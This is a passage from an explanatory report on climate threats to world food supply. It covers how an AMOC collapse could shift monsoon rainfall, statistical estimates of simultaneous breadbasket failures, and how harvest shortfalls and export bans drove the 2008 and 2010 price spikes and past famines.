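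The predicted drying is also uncertain. Ansberque and colleagues (EGU) studied a stalagmite from western Ireland and found that rainfall rose suddenly about 8,600 years ago, when the AMOC seems to have slowed. They note that climate models also project more rain over parts of Britain and Ireland as the AMOC weakens. The predicted drying and the increase in rain could both be right if storms brought more rain in winter while summers became drier, which would still be bad for crops. But Ritchie and colleagues' result depends heavily on rainfall in a few months of the year, and models predict rainfall less reliably than temperature.

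### Where the tropical rain would go

The heaviest tropical rain falls in a belt near the equator, where winds from the two hemispheres meet and moist air rises. The belt tends to move towards whichever hemisphere is warmer. Because the AMOC carries heat from south to north, a collapse would cool the northern hemisphere, warm the southern one slightly, and shift the rain south.

Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) compared how monsoon rain changed in several climate models after a collapse. The table gives their averages for yearly rainfall, as quoted in the working paper *Assessing the Risk of Global Catastrophic Food Failure from AMOC Collapse* (2025).

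| Monsoon | Change in yearly rainfall | Important crops in the region |
|---|---|---|
| West African | −29% | Millet, sorghum, maize |
| Indian | −19% | Rice, wheat, pulses |
| East Asian | −4% | Rice, maize, wheat |
| South American | +44% | Soybean, maize, sugar cane |

West Africa would probably suffer most relative to its size. Few farmers there irrigate, and in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, many already have barely enough rain for millet. Losing 29 per cent of that rain would put much of the land out of use. World grain supply would hardly change, because the region exports little, but tens of millions of people there depend on what they or their neighbours grow.

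India matters more for the global total, since it grows over a quarter of the world's rice. A 19 per cent fall in yearly rainfall would be about as severe as the country's worst monsoon failures of recent decades, but it would be the new average. Irrigation covers around half of India's cropland and would protect many farmers at first. But much of the water comes from wells that the monsoon refills, and farmers in the north-west already pump it out faster than the rain replaces it.

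China would lose little rain on average. Brazil would gain a lot, which could lengthen the season for its second maize crop and offset some of the drying from a damaged Amazon. But the extra rain could also wash away soil and rot soybeans before harvest. Another study that Keating cites found that the Amazon's wet and dry seasons would swap places. Farmers could adjust their sowing dates, but the forest could not adapt as easily.

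### Would the world lose 11 per cent of its crops?

The working paper *Assessing the Risk of Global Catastrophic Food Failure from AMOC Collapse* estimates that a collapse would cut world crop yields by about 11 per cent, raise food prices by 30 to 100 per cent and leave 100 to 500 million more people undernourished. Its author is an independent researcher who worked with ALLFED. The 11 per cent is an average of regional losses from earlier publications, weighted by each region's production. These losses include up to 30 per cent in Europe's main grain regions, 10 per cent for Indian rice and nearly all production in the Sahel. Where the author found no estimate, they assumed a loss of 5 per cent.

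A rough reconstruction for cereals shows which of these inputs matter. It uses approximate shares of world production, and it applies the highest European figure to all of Europe and the Indian rice figure to all of India's cereals.

| Region | Share of world cereals | Assumed loss | Contribution to world loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, with Russia and Ukraine | 18% | 30% | 5.4 points |
| India | 12% | 10% | 1.2 points |
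| Sahel | 1% | 100% | 1.0 point |
| Everywhere else | 69% | 5% | 3.5 points |
| World | 100% | | 11.1% |

About half of the estimated world loss comes from Europe, and about a third comes from the 5 per cent loss assumed for the rest of the world. If Europe lost 15 per cent on average instead of 30, the world loss would be 8 per cent. With Europe's loss still at 30 per cent, the world loss would be less than 8 per cent if the rest of the world lost nothing, and nearly 15 per cent if the rest of the world lost 10 per cent.

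The 5 per cent assumption is especially weak. It comes from Vellinga and Wood's 2002 study of plant growth worldwide, including forests and wild grassland. Crops could do better than wild plants, because farmers irrigate and fertilise them, or worse, because they need the right weather in particular weeks. The figure is also a global average that already includes the worst-hit regions, so applying it to the remaining regions counts some of the damage twice. The remaining regions include the United States and China, the world's two largest producers of crop calories. Cooler summers might even help American maize.

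The author describes the 11 per cent as an initial estimate and calls for proper crop modelling, especially for those two countries. Such a study would run the crop models from earlier sections with weather from a simulated collapse. Nobody appears to have published one for the whole world yet, so 11 per cent is a rough guide rather than a forecast, and the loss could be anywhere from a few per cent to the mid-teens. Governments have not prepared much either. *Sweden's Food System Vulnerability to AMOC Collapse* (Rost, 2026) found that Swedish plans for farming and food security do not address the risk.

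Even if the 11 per cent figure is right, the loss would be similar to what Hultgren and colleagues expect from 2 °C of further warming. If a loss of that size were shared evenly, everyone would still have enough food. An AMOC collapse would be much more dangerous if its effects came on top of severe warming or arrived too quickly for farmers to adjust.

### A collapse in a warmer world

A collapse might cool a warming planet for a century or two and then warm it slightly. Frölicher and colleagues (EGU) simulated a world that settles at 2 °C of warming while the AMOC falls to a fifth of its original strength. By the late twenty-second century, the planet was 0.8 °C cooler than it would otherwise have been, and plants, especially in the Amazon, had absorbed enough carbon to lower atmospheric carbon dioxide by 13 parts per million. Adding the same amount of fresh water to a pre-industrial ocean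 changed surface temperatures much more.

In the longer run, a collapse could add carbon dioxide to the air. PIK's *AMOC collapse could turn Southern Ocean into carbon source* (2026) describes simulations by Nian and colleagues in which a collapse stirs up carbon-rich deep water around Antarctica. Over hundreds of years, the sea releases enough carbon dioxide to warm the planet by 0.17 to 0.27 °C, even after allowing for the cooling caused by the collapse. In the same simulations, once the added fresh water stopped, the AMOC recovered at the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide but did not recover at 350 parts per million or more, and the air already holds over 420.

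An extra 0.2 °C would reduce harvests by about 1 per cent at Hultgren and colleagues' rate, spread over centuries. A cooling of 0.8 °C would help on average, and might protect hot regions from some heat damage, but the average is a poor guide to what individual farmers would face. A Punjabi farmer who gets a slightly cooler summer and a fifth less rain is probably worse off, and so is a French farmer whose winters become much colder while summers stay dry. Higher carbon dioxide would still help some crops, though it can't make up for a failed monsoon.

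The speed of the collapse matters as much as the total loss. The working paper gives a range of 15 to more than 50 years. Spread over 50 years, an 11 per cent loss is a little over 0.2 per cent a year. Yields of the main crops have been growing by 1 per cent a year or more, so world harvests could keep rising. Over 15 years, the loss is nearly 0.8 per cent a year, which together with the damage from warming could stop that growth.

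In the worst-hit regions, farming could not plausibly improve fast enough to offset the losses. If Europe lost 30 per cent of its yields over fifteen years, they would fall by more than 2 per cent a year. Europe, which now exports grain, would have to import it when India might need imports too. Both could probably buy enough if harvests in the Americas held up. The decline would also be uneven, because natural swings in the weather would continue as average conditions worsened. A cold, dry year in Europe could therefore coincide with a weak monsoon long before the AMOC had finished collapsing.

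## Could several major crop regions fail in the same year?

A cold, dry year in Europe could coincide with a weak Indian monsoon even if the AMOC never collapsed. Every year, farmers somewhere have a terrible harvest, but the world total barely changes because farmers elsewhere usually have average or good harvests. In a multiple breadbasket failure, too many regions have bad harvests at once for the others to make up the loss.

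### Why is the world's harvest so steady?

Imagine five regions that grow equal amounts of grain, each with a harvest that typically varies by 10 per cent from year to year. If their harvests are unrelated, the total varies by only 4.5 per cent. In general,

variation of the total = s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

where s is the variation in each region, n is the number of regions, and r is the correlation between any two of them. The correlation is 0 if their harvests are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If r is 0.3, the total varies by 6.6 per cent. If r is 1, it varies by the full 10 per cent, and growing grain in five places is no safer than growing it in one.

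Low correlation between harvests in different places is the main reason Botswana could lose 80 per cent of its expected crop in one year while the worst world shortfall in six decades was about 5.5 per cent. In *Synchronized failure of global crop production*, Mehrabi and Ramankutty (2019) argue that keeping this correlation low should be central to planning for future food demand. Trade also relies on it, because when several breadbaskets fail together, importers have fewer alternative suppliers and exporters are more likely to restrict sales (Anderson 2023).

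The typical variation is a poor guide to the rare years that matter most. Suppose each of the five regions has a 10 per cent chance of a bad year. The table shows what happens if the regions are independent and if they share a driver. In the second case, weather in one year out of five raises the chance to 30 per cent everywhere, and in the other four years the chance is 5 per cent, so each region still averages 10 per cent. In the last column, the regions have no shared driver, but each has a 20 per cent chance of a bad year.

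| Regions with a bad year | Independent, 10% each | Shared driver, 10% each on average | Independent, 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 65% | 33% |
| One | 33% | 23% | 41% |
| Two | 7.3% | 7.9% | 20% |
| Three or more | 0.9% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| All five | 1 year in 100,000 | 1 year in 2,100 | 1 year in 3,100 |

The shared driver makes it four times as likely that three or more regions fail in the same year, although no single region fails more often than before. Years with no failures also become more common. Doubling every region's risk has a larger effect, making it nearly seven times as likely that three or more regions fail in the same year, even without any link between them. Climate change could both raise the risk in individual regions and link their weather, but the evidence that it raises the risk is much stronger.

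### More heat everywhere

Warming makes harvests less steady as well as smaller, even if the weather becomes no more variable. Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues (2018), in *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks*, explain this by the shape of the curve relating yield to temperature. The curve is almost flat near the best temperature for a crop, so a slightly hot year does little harm, but it falls steeply at higher temperatures, where the same extra heat reduces yield much more.

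Suppose a crop's yield is 100 at its best temperature and falls by 2 × d², where d is the distance from that temperature in degrees Celsius. If the average summer is ideal and individual summers are up to 1 °C warmer or cooler, yields stay between 98 and 100. If the average summer becomes 2 °C hotter, the same variation in temperature produces yields between 82 and 98. These numbers are only an illustration, but yields would also be lower and vary more in every region that is already hotter than the best temperature for its crops.

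A 2025 study led by Jonathan Proctor estimated that each degree of warming increases year-to-year variability in yields worldwide by 7 per cent for maize, 10 per cent for sorghum and 19 per cent for soybean. If yields followed a normal curve, 2 °C of further warming would make a once-in-a-century failure happen about every 50 years for maize and every 20 to 25 years for soybean. According to *Climate change is making rollercoaster harvests the new normal*, published by UBC, where Proctor works, such failures could happen every decade by 2100.

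Iiyama, who summarised the study for the Japanese research centre JIRCAS, notes that local heat and water shortages cause most of the increase in variability. Irrigation could therefore prevent much of it, but demand for irrigation water already exceeds the sustainable supply in many farming regions.

### El Niño and La Niña

The best-known influence shared by distant crop regions is the temperature of the tropical Pacific. During an El Niño, warm water spreads east and the heaviest rain moves with it, which changes winds and rainfall across much of the world. The Indian monsoon is often weak, and Australia and southern Africa tend to be dry. La Niña, the cold phase, more often brings drought to Argentina and the southern United States. *Climate Variability Poses a Correlated Risk to Global Food Production* (Anderson, 2018) treats both phases as a risk many countries face at the same time.

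El Niño also helps some farmers. It usually brings good rain to Argentina, which partly makes up for losses in Australia. Anderson and colleagues calculated that El Niño and three other natural climate cycles together explain 18 per cent of the variation in world maize production, but only 7 per cent for soybean and 6 per cent for wheat, because gains in some places offset losses in others. They identified 1983, after a very strong El Niño, as the year with the most widespread simultaneous failures on record. But the largest loss of total crop calories came in 1988, mostly from a drought in one country. A very strong El Niño, such as the present one or the one that preceded the famines of the 1870s, may also affect more regions than would be expected from the averages.

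Recent work also links simultaneous crop failures to La Niña. In *Climate fingerprints of Multi-Crop Multi-Breadbasket failures*, Happé, Hamed and colleagues (2026) found that years in which several crops did badly in several breadbaskets shared hot, dry weather in many places at once, waves in the high-altitude winds, and a pattern of sea temperatures like that of La Niña. This sea temperature pattern has become more frequent, but climate models often fail to reproduce the trend, so nobody knows whether warming caused it or whether it will continue. *Larger-scale ocean-atmospheric patterns drive synergistic variability and world-wide volatility of wheat yields* similarly reports that simultaneous wheat losses have become more common over the past two decades, but that period contains only a handful of El Niños and La Niñas.

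### A meandering jet stream

The jet stream is a band of fast wind, roughly ten kilometres up, that circles the middle latitudes from west to east. It bends north and south in waves. Summer weather is usually hot and dry under a northward bend, or ridge, and cooler and often wet under a southward bend. Sometimes the waves grow large and stay in place for a week or more. Because they extend around the planet, several major crop regions can then have a heatwave at the same time.

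Kornhuber, Lesk and colleagues (2023), in *Risks of synchronized low yields are underestimated*, studied patterns with five and seven ridges, which they call wave-5 and wave-7. They calculated each wave's strength for every summer week from 1960 to 2014 and counted an event when that strength was at least 1.5 standard deviations above its average. This gave 62 wave-5 and 54 wave-7 events. They then compared combined maize and wheat yields in North America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, India and East Asia between years with two or more events and years with none.

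In years with several wave-7 events, yields were about 7 per cent lower in East Asia, 6 per cent lower in North America and 3 per cent lower in Eastern Europe. The average loss across the five regions was 2 to 3 per cent. Losses from wave-5 events were smaller, averaging 1 to 3 per cent, with the largest, 3.7 per cent, in Eastern Europe. Western Europe lost little in either case, possibly because its main crop is winter wheat, which grows mostly before summer. The five regions grow about two thirds of the world's maize and 70 per cent of its wheat, so an average loss of 3 per cent there would cut the world harvest of these crops by about 2 per cent.

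Wave events also made it more likely that two regions had poor harvests in the same year, though "poor" here only means below the trend, which describes about half of all harvests. North America and Western Europe both had poor harvests in 6 of the 15 years with several wave-7 events (40 per cent) and in 5 of the 20 years with none (25 per cent), so joint poor harvests were 60 per cent more likely in the years with several events. These numbers are small, and if the waves made no difference to this pair, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. The overall pattern is more convincing than any one pair, because across the regions wave events generally raised the chance of joint poor harvests and lowered the chance of joint good ones.

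More worryingly, climate models reproduce the winds in these wave events much better than the weather at the surface. Kornhuber and colleagues compared maps of real and simulated events, using a score on which 1 is a perfect match. Winds scored 0.89 for wave-7 and 0.82 for wave-5, but surface temperatures scored only 0.35 and 0.03, and rainfall scored even lower. When the team ran a crop model with the simulated weather, wave-7 events caused almost no average loss, and the model underestimated the damage in East Asia by 9 percentage points. The average loss for wave-5 was about right, but only because the model overestimated damage in North America and underestimated it elsewhere.

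When given a reconstruction of the real weather, the same crop model produced losses in North America, Eastern Europe and India that agreed with farm statistics, so the error in these regions comes largely from the simulated weather. The crop simulations came from the same project that Jägermeyr and colleagues used for their projections, so those projections probably also underestimate the harm from a stalled jet stream.

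Kornhuber and colleagues found no trend in the number of wave events since 1960, and the models don't project stronger waves under high emissions, so the study doesn't support the claim that warming is making the jet stream more erratic. The models do project extra heat under some of the ridges, beyond the general warming. In North America, this extra heat makes the projected loss in wave-7 years about 6 percentage points larger in the second half of the century than in the historical simulations. The same models reproduce past losses badly, so the true change could easily be larger or smaller.

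### How dry soil deepens a drought

When soil dries out, sunlight that would have evaporated water heats the air instead. The hotter air draws more water out of soil and leaves, which dries the land further. Less evaporation also means less moisture for rain, and wind can carry the hot, dry air to farmland elsewhere.

Li, Keune and colleagues (2023), in *Land–atmosphere feedbacks contribute to crop failure in global rainfed breadbaskets*, looked for this feedback in 75 regions that grow maize, wheat, soybean or rice mainly without irrigation. They adjusted harvests for improvements in technology, then picked each region's nine worst between 1983 and 2015. Average losses in those years were 15 per cent for wheat and 7 per cent for rice, though some regions lost up to half their crop. The team then simulated the movement of two million parcels of air and traced those above each region back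 for up to fifteen days to find where they picked up heat and moisture.

In dry regions, maize losses averaged 21.6 per cent in bad years when land both upwind and within the region supplied less moisture and more heat than usual, compared with 15.2 per cent in other bad years. Losses were thus 42 per cent larger, but some of that difference probably reflects how severe the drought was to begin with, because a severe drought both ruins more of the crop and dries more of the surrounding land. The 42 per cent is therefore an upper estimate of what the feedback adds, and Li, Keune and colleagues warn that their statistics don't prove cause.

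The feedback from dry land needs something else to start it. In dry wheat regions, 76 per cent of the bad years began with less moisture than usual arriving from the ocean. Once a drought has started, dry land can spread it across a continent, for example from one part of the American plains to another, but can't directly spread it from Iowa to Punjab. The feedback therefore makes joint failures larger mainly by deepening droughts that El Niño or the jet stream has already caused in several places.

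### Maize at 2 and 4 °C

Tigchelaar and colleagues produced the most widely quoted estimate of joint failure, which is for maize. They fitted statistical models of yield to past heat and rainfall in seven types of growing region. They then added 2 or 4 °C of global warming to the temperatures of 1979–2008, keeping the year-to-year variation. The table gives the yearly chance that yields in each country's most productive area fall more than 10 per cent below their 1999–2008 average.

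| | Recent climate | 2 °C warmer | 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 69% | 100% |
| China | 7% | 46% | 99% |
| Brazil | 1% | 39% | 91% |
| Argentina | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| Ukraine | 3% | 52% | 98% |
| Four largest exporters together | 0% | 7% | 86% |
| Four largest producers together | 0% | 6% | 87% |

The four exporters, the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine, supplied 87 per cent of the world's maize exports. The four producers, which include China instead of Ukraine, grew 68 per cent of the world's maize. The paper also gives 87 per cent as the chance of a joint loss among the top producers at 4 °C. Later writers sometimes confuse the two figures and give 87 per cent as a share of production.

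Readers can check the joint figures by multiplication, because Tigchelaar and colleagues assume that weather in the different types of region is independent. For the exporters at 2 °C,

0.686 × 0.387 × 0.500 × 0.518 = 0.069

or 7 per cent. The whole increase therefore comes from higher risk in each country, as in the last column of the five-region example. No El Niño or jet stream links their bad years.

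The baseline matters even more, because losses are measured against the old average. By this estimate, 4 °C of warming would reduce average maize production by 46 per cent in the United States, 29 per cent in Argentina and 19 per cent in Brazil, so a year more than 10 per cent below the old average would be ordinary. The 86 per cent figure therefore measures a lasting fall in yields, spread over many decades, and is little help in estimating how often the world would suffer a sudden shock. At 2 °C the figure reflects both the lasting fall and sudden shocks, since average US production would already be 18 per cent lower.

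Several other assumptions make the result too pessimistic. The paper assumes that farming methods and seeds don't change, although US maize yields have already risen by roughly a quarter since the baseline period. It also assumes that extra carbon dioxide gives no benefit, which is reasonable for maize except in droughts. But it leaves out drier growing seasons, more variable temperatures and other things that would make losses worse. Battisti called this "a conservative approach" in the University of Washington's *warmer climate will dramatically increase the volatility of global corn crops* (2018). That is a fair description of how the paper treats weather, but not of its assumption that farmers won't change their methods or seeds.

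The paper adds both amounts of warming to the climate of the late twentieth century, although Carbon Brief's *Climate change could heighten risk of global food production ‘shocks’*, which Tigchelaar wrote, describes them as above pre-industrial levels. They correspond to about 2.6 and 4.6 °C above late nineteenth-century temperatures. Current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C by 2100, slightly above the first level and far below the second.

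### Record droughts from ordinary bad years

*Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events* (Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua, 2026) examines the likelihood of a maize drought far larger than any before it. The study uses six climate models, each run at least ten times from different starting points, and covers six regions that grow most of the world's maize. For each year, it measures the share of maize land where the top 10 centimetres of soil were unusually dry. It counts a drought as "record-shattering" if that share beat the previous record by at least 5 per cent.

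Under moderate emissions, the estimated chance of at least one such drought between 2026 and 2099 was 52 per cent, with a range of 32 to 80 per cent across the models. Under high emissions, it was 60 per cent. For the next three decades, the chance was at least 28 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent if soil moisture had no long-term trend.

Under moderate emissions, 73 per cent of these droughts happened without a record-shattering drought in any single region, and only 2 per cent involved two or more. Usually several regions each had a drought that would rank in the worst fifth of the previous thirty years. Each government might regard its own drought as manageable and fail to notice how many other regions were also in drought.

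Long-term drying in Brazil, Europe and the United States caused most of the increase, while changes in year-to-year variability made little difference. Argentina, China and India dried little or became wetter, so their farmers could offset some of the losses elsewhere. Projections of drying vary widely between models, as they do in Bevacqua and colleagues' ranking, where breadbasket drought is more common at 2 °C in the worst models than at 4 °C on average across models.

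The measure is better at showing how unusual a drought is than how severe it is. The yearly probability of these droughts peaks around mid-century and then levels off or falls, because drying slows and new records become rarer, even though much more land is dry by then. Nobody has yet run these droughts through crop models, so their effect on the maize harvest is unknown.

### Why do the estimates differ so much?

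A widely cited study by Gaupp, Hall and colleagues, *Increasing risks of multiple breadbasket failure under 1.5 and 2°C global warming* (2019), seems at first to show a far greater danger than Tigchelaar and colleagues do. It estimated the chance that bad weather strikes five breadbaskets in the same year. For maize and soybean, these were in the United States, Argentina, Brazil, China and India. For wheat, Australia replaced Brazil. The study left out Europe, Russia and Ukraine because their regional records were too short.

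| Crop | 2006–2015 climate | 1.5 °C | 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| Soybean | 5% | 12% | 14% |
| Maize | 6% | 39% | 54% |

Gaupp and colleagues measure warming from the late nineteenth century. Their estimated chance of a maize failure at 2 °C is about eight times Tigchelaar and colleagues' estimate for 2.6 °C, and it covers five regions instead of four. The estimate is higher because Gaupp and colleagues used a much looser definition of failure. They used past records to find the temperature or rainfall associated with the worst quarter of yields in each region, then counted every year with weather at least that bad as a failure. In regions with limits for both heat and rain, crossing either one was enough.

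If the regions were independent, a 6 per cent chance of bad weather in all five would mean that each had bad weather in 57 per cent of years. At 2 °C, each would have it in 88 per cent of years. In this study, then, a maize "failure" is closer to a normal year than to a disaster. Recent experience supports this. The planet is now at about 1.4 °C, where the estimates imply a joint maize failure in roughly one year out of three, yet the world's cereal harvest reached a record in 2025. Either the weather counted as "failure" does much less harm than a failed harvest would, or the single climate model behind the figures overestimates how often it occurs.

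The losses lead to the same conclusion. A failure that only just met the definition in all five regions would cost about 20 million tonnes of maize, or roughly 2 per cent of world production in 2012. In 1988 the world lost 56 million. Gaupp and colleagues are clear that theirs is a minimum, and some joint failures would be far worse, but the probabilities apply to the mild ones too. (The abstract says that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would avoid losses of "2 753 million" tonnes of maize, more than twice the world's harvest. The correct figure, in the body of the paper, is 2.753 million.)

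Small changes in the definition of crop failure greatly change the chance that several regions fail in the same year. If failure means a harvest in the worst half of years, the chance that five independent regions all fail together is 3 per cent. It falls to 0.1 per cent for the worst quarter and to one in 100,000 for the worst tenth. *Shifting dominant periods in extreme climate impacts under global warming* counts only yields as low as those in the worst 2.5 per cent of pre-industrial years. By that standard, five independent regions would fail together about once in 100 million years in the pre-industrial climate.

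| Study | What counts as failure | Where | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kornhuber and colleagues | Yields of maize and wheat below trend | North America and Western Europe | 25% in years without wave-7 events, 40% with several |
| Gaupp and colleagues | Weather that goes with the worst quarter of yields | Five maize regions | 6% a year recently, 54% at 2 °C |
| Tigchelaar and colleagues | Yields over 10% below the 1999–2008 average | Four largest maize exporters | Almost 0% a year recently, 7% at about 2.6 °C |
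| Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua | Drought area at least 5% above the old record | Six maize regions | 52% at least once by 2099, or about 1% a year |

Gradual declines in yield count as crop failure if harvests are compared with a fixed baseline, but only sudden losses count if the baseline moves with recent harvests. U.S. crop insurance uses a moving baseline, typically the average of a farm's last ten harvests. In *Climate-Driven Doubling of U.S. Maize Loss Probability*, Pottinger, Connor and colleagues (2024) estimated how often maize yields in the Corn Belt would fall more than 25 per cent below that baseline. Under moderate emissions, the chance roughly doubles by mid-century. The estimate is for individual groups of fields, whose yields vary far more than a whole region's, but it shows that sudden losses could become more common even after farmers and insurers have lowered their expectations.

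The link between regions matters less than the definition, and it doesn't always increase the danger. *Changing risks of simultaneous global breadbasket failure* (Gaupp, Hall and colleagues, 2019), a separate study of past weather, tested what happens if the regions are treated as independent. For wheat, this underestimated the chance of joint failures after 1990. For maize, it overestimated the chance of the most extreme joint failures, because good weather in some regions tends to accompany bad weather in others. *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production* reports the study's estimate that the yearly chance of bad weather in all the maize breadbaskets rose from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent between the two halves of the record. That is well below the 6 per cent in the team's other paper, partly because that paper covered only five regions, leaving out Europe, and used a climate model instead of past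 weather.

Records can also be too short to include the worst extremes that today's climate could produce. *Potential for surprising heat and drought events in wheat-producing regions* warns that most estimates of joint failure cover only how often past shocks might coincide. A heatwave worse than any on record could push wheat in the United States or China past a threshold that it never reached in past harvests.

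### How large could a joint failure be?

Gaupp and colleagues list the largest past shocks to single crops. The world lost 56 million tonnes of maize in 1988 (roughly 12 per cent of what farmers would otherwise have harvested), 7 million tonnes of soybean in the same season (roughly 7 per cent) and 37 million tonnes of wheat in 2003 (roughly 6 per cent). The maize and soybean losses came mostly from the United States, but the wheat loss was a multiple breadbasket failure, with heat and drought in Europe and Russia and smaller sown areas in India and China.

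Much larger losses are physically possible. The 25 wheat regions that Li, Keune and colleagues studied grow about 80 per cent of the world's wheat and lose an average of 15 per cent of their crop in a bad year. If all of them had an ordinary bad year at once, the world would lose about 12 per cent of its wheat, twice the 2003 shock. This is extremely unlikely, though it would not require record-breaking weather.

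A 10 per cent loss of all crop calories is harder to reach. The American drought of 1988 left the world total just over 5.5 per cent below trend. For the loss to reach 10 per cent, other regions growing about 30 per cent of the world's crop calories would have had to lose 15 per cent of their crops, with average harvests everywhere else. A weak monsoon in India and a heatwave in China or Europe could plausibly cause losses on that scale. A loss of 20 or 30 per cent in one year would require severe failures of several crops on almost every continent, and none of these studies projects such a loss from weather alone.

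The largest modelled losses occur at very high warming. At 4 °C above late twentieth-century temperatures, Tigchelaar and colleagues find a 48 per cent chance each year that the best maize areas of all four top producers lose more than 20 per cent of their harvest. If the rest of each country lost the same share, the world would lose at least 14 per cent of its maize, or about 5 per cent of all cereals. Wheat and soybean would probably suffer in the same years. But farmers would have had most of a century to switch to other crops.

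These drivers are less alarming in how long they last. A stalled jet stream lasts for weeks, and most El Niños last about a year. In the five-region example with a shared driver, three or more regions fail in 3.4 per cent of years. If one year had no influence on the next, the chance of this happening in both of two given consecutive years would be about one in 900. The main exception is La Niña, which can last for three years, as it did from 2020 to 2023.

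## How could lost harvests turn into mass hunger or social collapse?

If several breadbaskets fail in the same summer and the world harvest comes in 5 per cent short, people at first eat as much as before, because merchants and governments sell grain from earlier harvests. As stocks run down, traders bid more for what remains, since they can no longer rely on a reserve if the next harvest is also poor. Exporting governments restrict sales abroad as bread prices rise at home, and importing governments order more than they need because they fear finding nothing to buy later. The higher prices force poor households to eat less but barely affect rich ones.

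### How a small shortage becomes a large price rise

People don't eat much less when food gets more expensive, so prices must rise a lot to bring consumption down to a smaller supply. In *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, Roberts and Schlenker (2013) used past weather swings to measure how buyers and farmers respond to prices. They estimated that American ethanol rules, which divert about 5 per cent of the calories in the world's main staples, raise prices by about 30 per cent, or 20 per cent after counting the by-products fed to animals. These estimates imply that losing 1 per cent of supply raises prices by roughly 6 per cent.

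Trade restrictions make the rise larger. When a government shields its own consumers from the world price, they go on eating as before, and everyone else has to absorb the whole shortage. In a simplified form,

price rise = L / (ε × (1 − s))

where L is the share of supply lost, ε is the combined response of buyers and farmers (about 0.17 on Roberts and Schlenker's figures), and s is the share of world consumption in shielded countries. With no shielding, a 5 per cent loss raises the price by 29 per cent. If countries that eat 45 per cent of the grain shield themselves, the price rises by 53 per cent. For a 10 per cent loss the figures are 59 and 107 per cent, although the estimate of ε comes from ordinary years and may not hold for a shock that large.

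Each government acts sensibly on its own, but their combined actions defeat their purpose. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson compare the governments to a stadium crowd in which everyone stands up to see better, so no one gets a better view.

How much a rise in grain prices hurts a family depends on the share of its income that it spends on grain. A family living on $3 a day might spend $1.20 of that on grain. If the price doubles, the same grain costs $2.40, and the money left for other food, medicine, rent and school falls from $1.80 to 60 cents. If the price triples, the grain costs $3.60, which is more than the family's whole income. A European household may see little change, because wheat accounts for only a small part of the price of a loaf of bread.

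### Rice in 2008 and wheat in 2010

In 2007–08 the price of rice tripled, although farmers had just harvested more rice than ever. The crisis began with low wheat stocks, caused by drought in Australia and poor harvests elsewhere, while expensive oil raised farmers' costs and the demand for biofuel. India, worried about the cost of importing wheat, restricted rice exports in October 2007 to keep more grain at home. Vietnam, Egypt and other countries also restricted exports. The Philippines, then the largest importer, bid for huge amounts at ever higher prices. Less than a tenth of the world's rice is traded internationally, so these decisions had a large effect on the price. Thai rice rose from about $330 a tonne in late 2007 to more than $900 in the spring.

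In *Rice Crisis Forensics* (2009), rice trade specialist Tom Slayton put most of the blame for the rice crisis on Asian governments. The price began to fall in May 2008, when news emerged that Japan might sell the Philippines some of the imported rice in its warehouses. Japan never had to deliver the rice. The Food Security Portal, an information service of the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), similarly recommends small, timely and public domestic releases of government grain to discourage traders from hoarding.

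In 2010, heat and drought cut Russia's wheat crop by a third, and in August the government banned grain exports. The price of wheat more than doubled between June 2010 and February 2011. But the Center for Global Development's *Another Food Price Spike* (2011) noted that no government had restricted rice exports this time, and rice stayed well below its 2008 price.

| | 2007–08 | 2010–11 |
|---|---|---|
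| World harvest | Cereals fell about 2% from 2004 to 2006, then rose to a record in 2007 | Wheat fell about 5% in 2010 |
| Price rise | Wheat more than doubled, rice nearly tripled | Wheat more than doubled |
| Share of the rise due to trade policy | 45% for rice, 30% for wheat | No comparable estimate is widely accepted |
| People pushed into poverty, by World Bank economists' estimates | 105 million | 44 million |

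The shares for 2007–08 come from *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms* (Martin and Anderson, 2011). They cover the whole price rise from 2005 to 2008 and include the effects of importers cutting tariffs as well as exporters restricting sales abroad. In 2010, wheat prices had already jumped before Russia announced its export ban, so the ban explains only part of the increase.

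Export bans protect some poor people. India and China, home to a large share of the world's poor, kept their domestic rice prices fairly steady in 2008. In *Food Price Spikes, Price Insulation, and Poverty*, Anderson, Ivanic and Martin (2013) weighed this benefit against the higher prices everyone else paid. They estimated that the policies pushed about 8 million more people into poverty on balance, but this result was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the bans moved hunger from one country to another more than they increased it.

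The effect on hunger is also less certain than people thought at the time. The Stanford economists Naylor and Falcon wrote that the 2008 spike had left over 1 billion people without secure access to food, but FAO later revised its method and found a much smaller rise in undernourishment. Neither crisis caused mass deaths worldwide. The worst loss of life was in Somalia, where about 258,000 people died in the famine of 2010–12. Drought and high prices there coincided with a war in which the armed group al-Shabaab kept out much of the food aid.

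### The famine of 1876–78

The closest precedent for a worldwide climate famine came between 1875 and 1878, when drought ruined crops in India, northern China, north-eastern Brazil and parts of Africa. Singh, Seager and colleagues (2018), in *Climate and the Global Famine of 1876–78*, reconstructed the weather from early instruments and tree rings. They found that monsoon Asia had its most intense drought in 800 years. A record El Niño in 1877–78 was the main driver, but it followed several years of a cool Pacific and coincided with record conditions in the Indian Ocean and the North Atlantic.

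Singh and colleagues put the deaths at more than 50 million, which looks high. The estimates that the historian Mike Davis collected in *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001) add up to between 16 and 31 million deaths in India, China and Brazil for 1876–79. Davis reaches 32 to 61 million only by including a second wave of famines around 1900. Deaths in Africa would add to the first total, but nobody counted them. World population was about 1.4 billion, so even 50 million deaths would be under 4 per cent, well below the 10 per cent that Kemp and colleagues use for global decimation risk.

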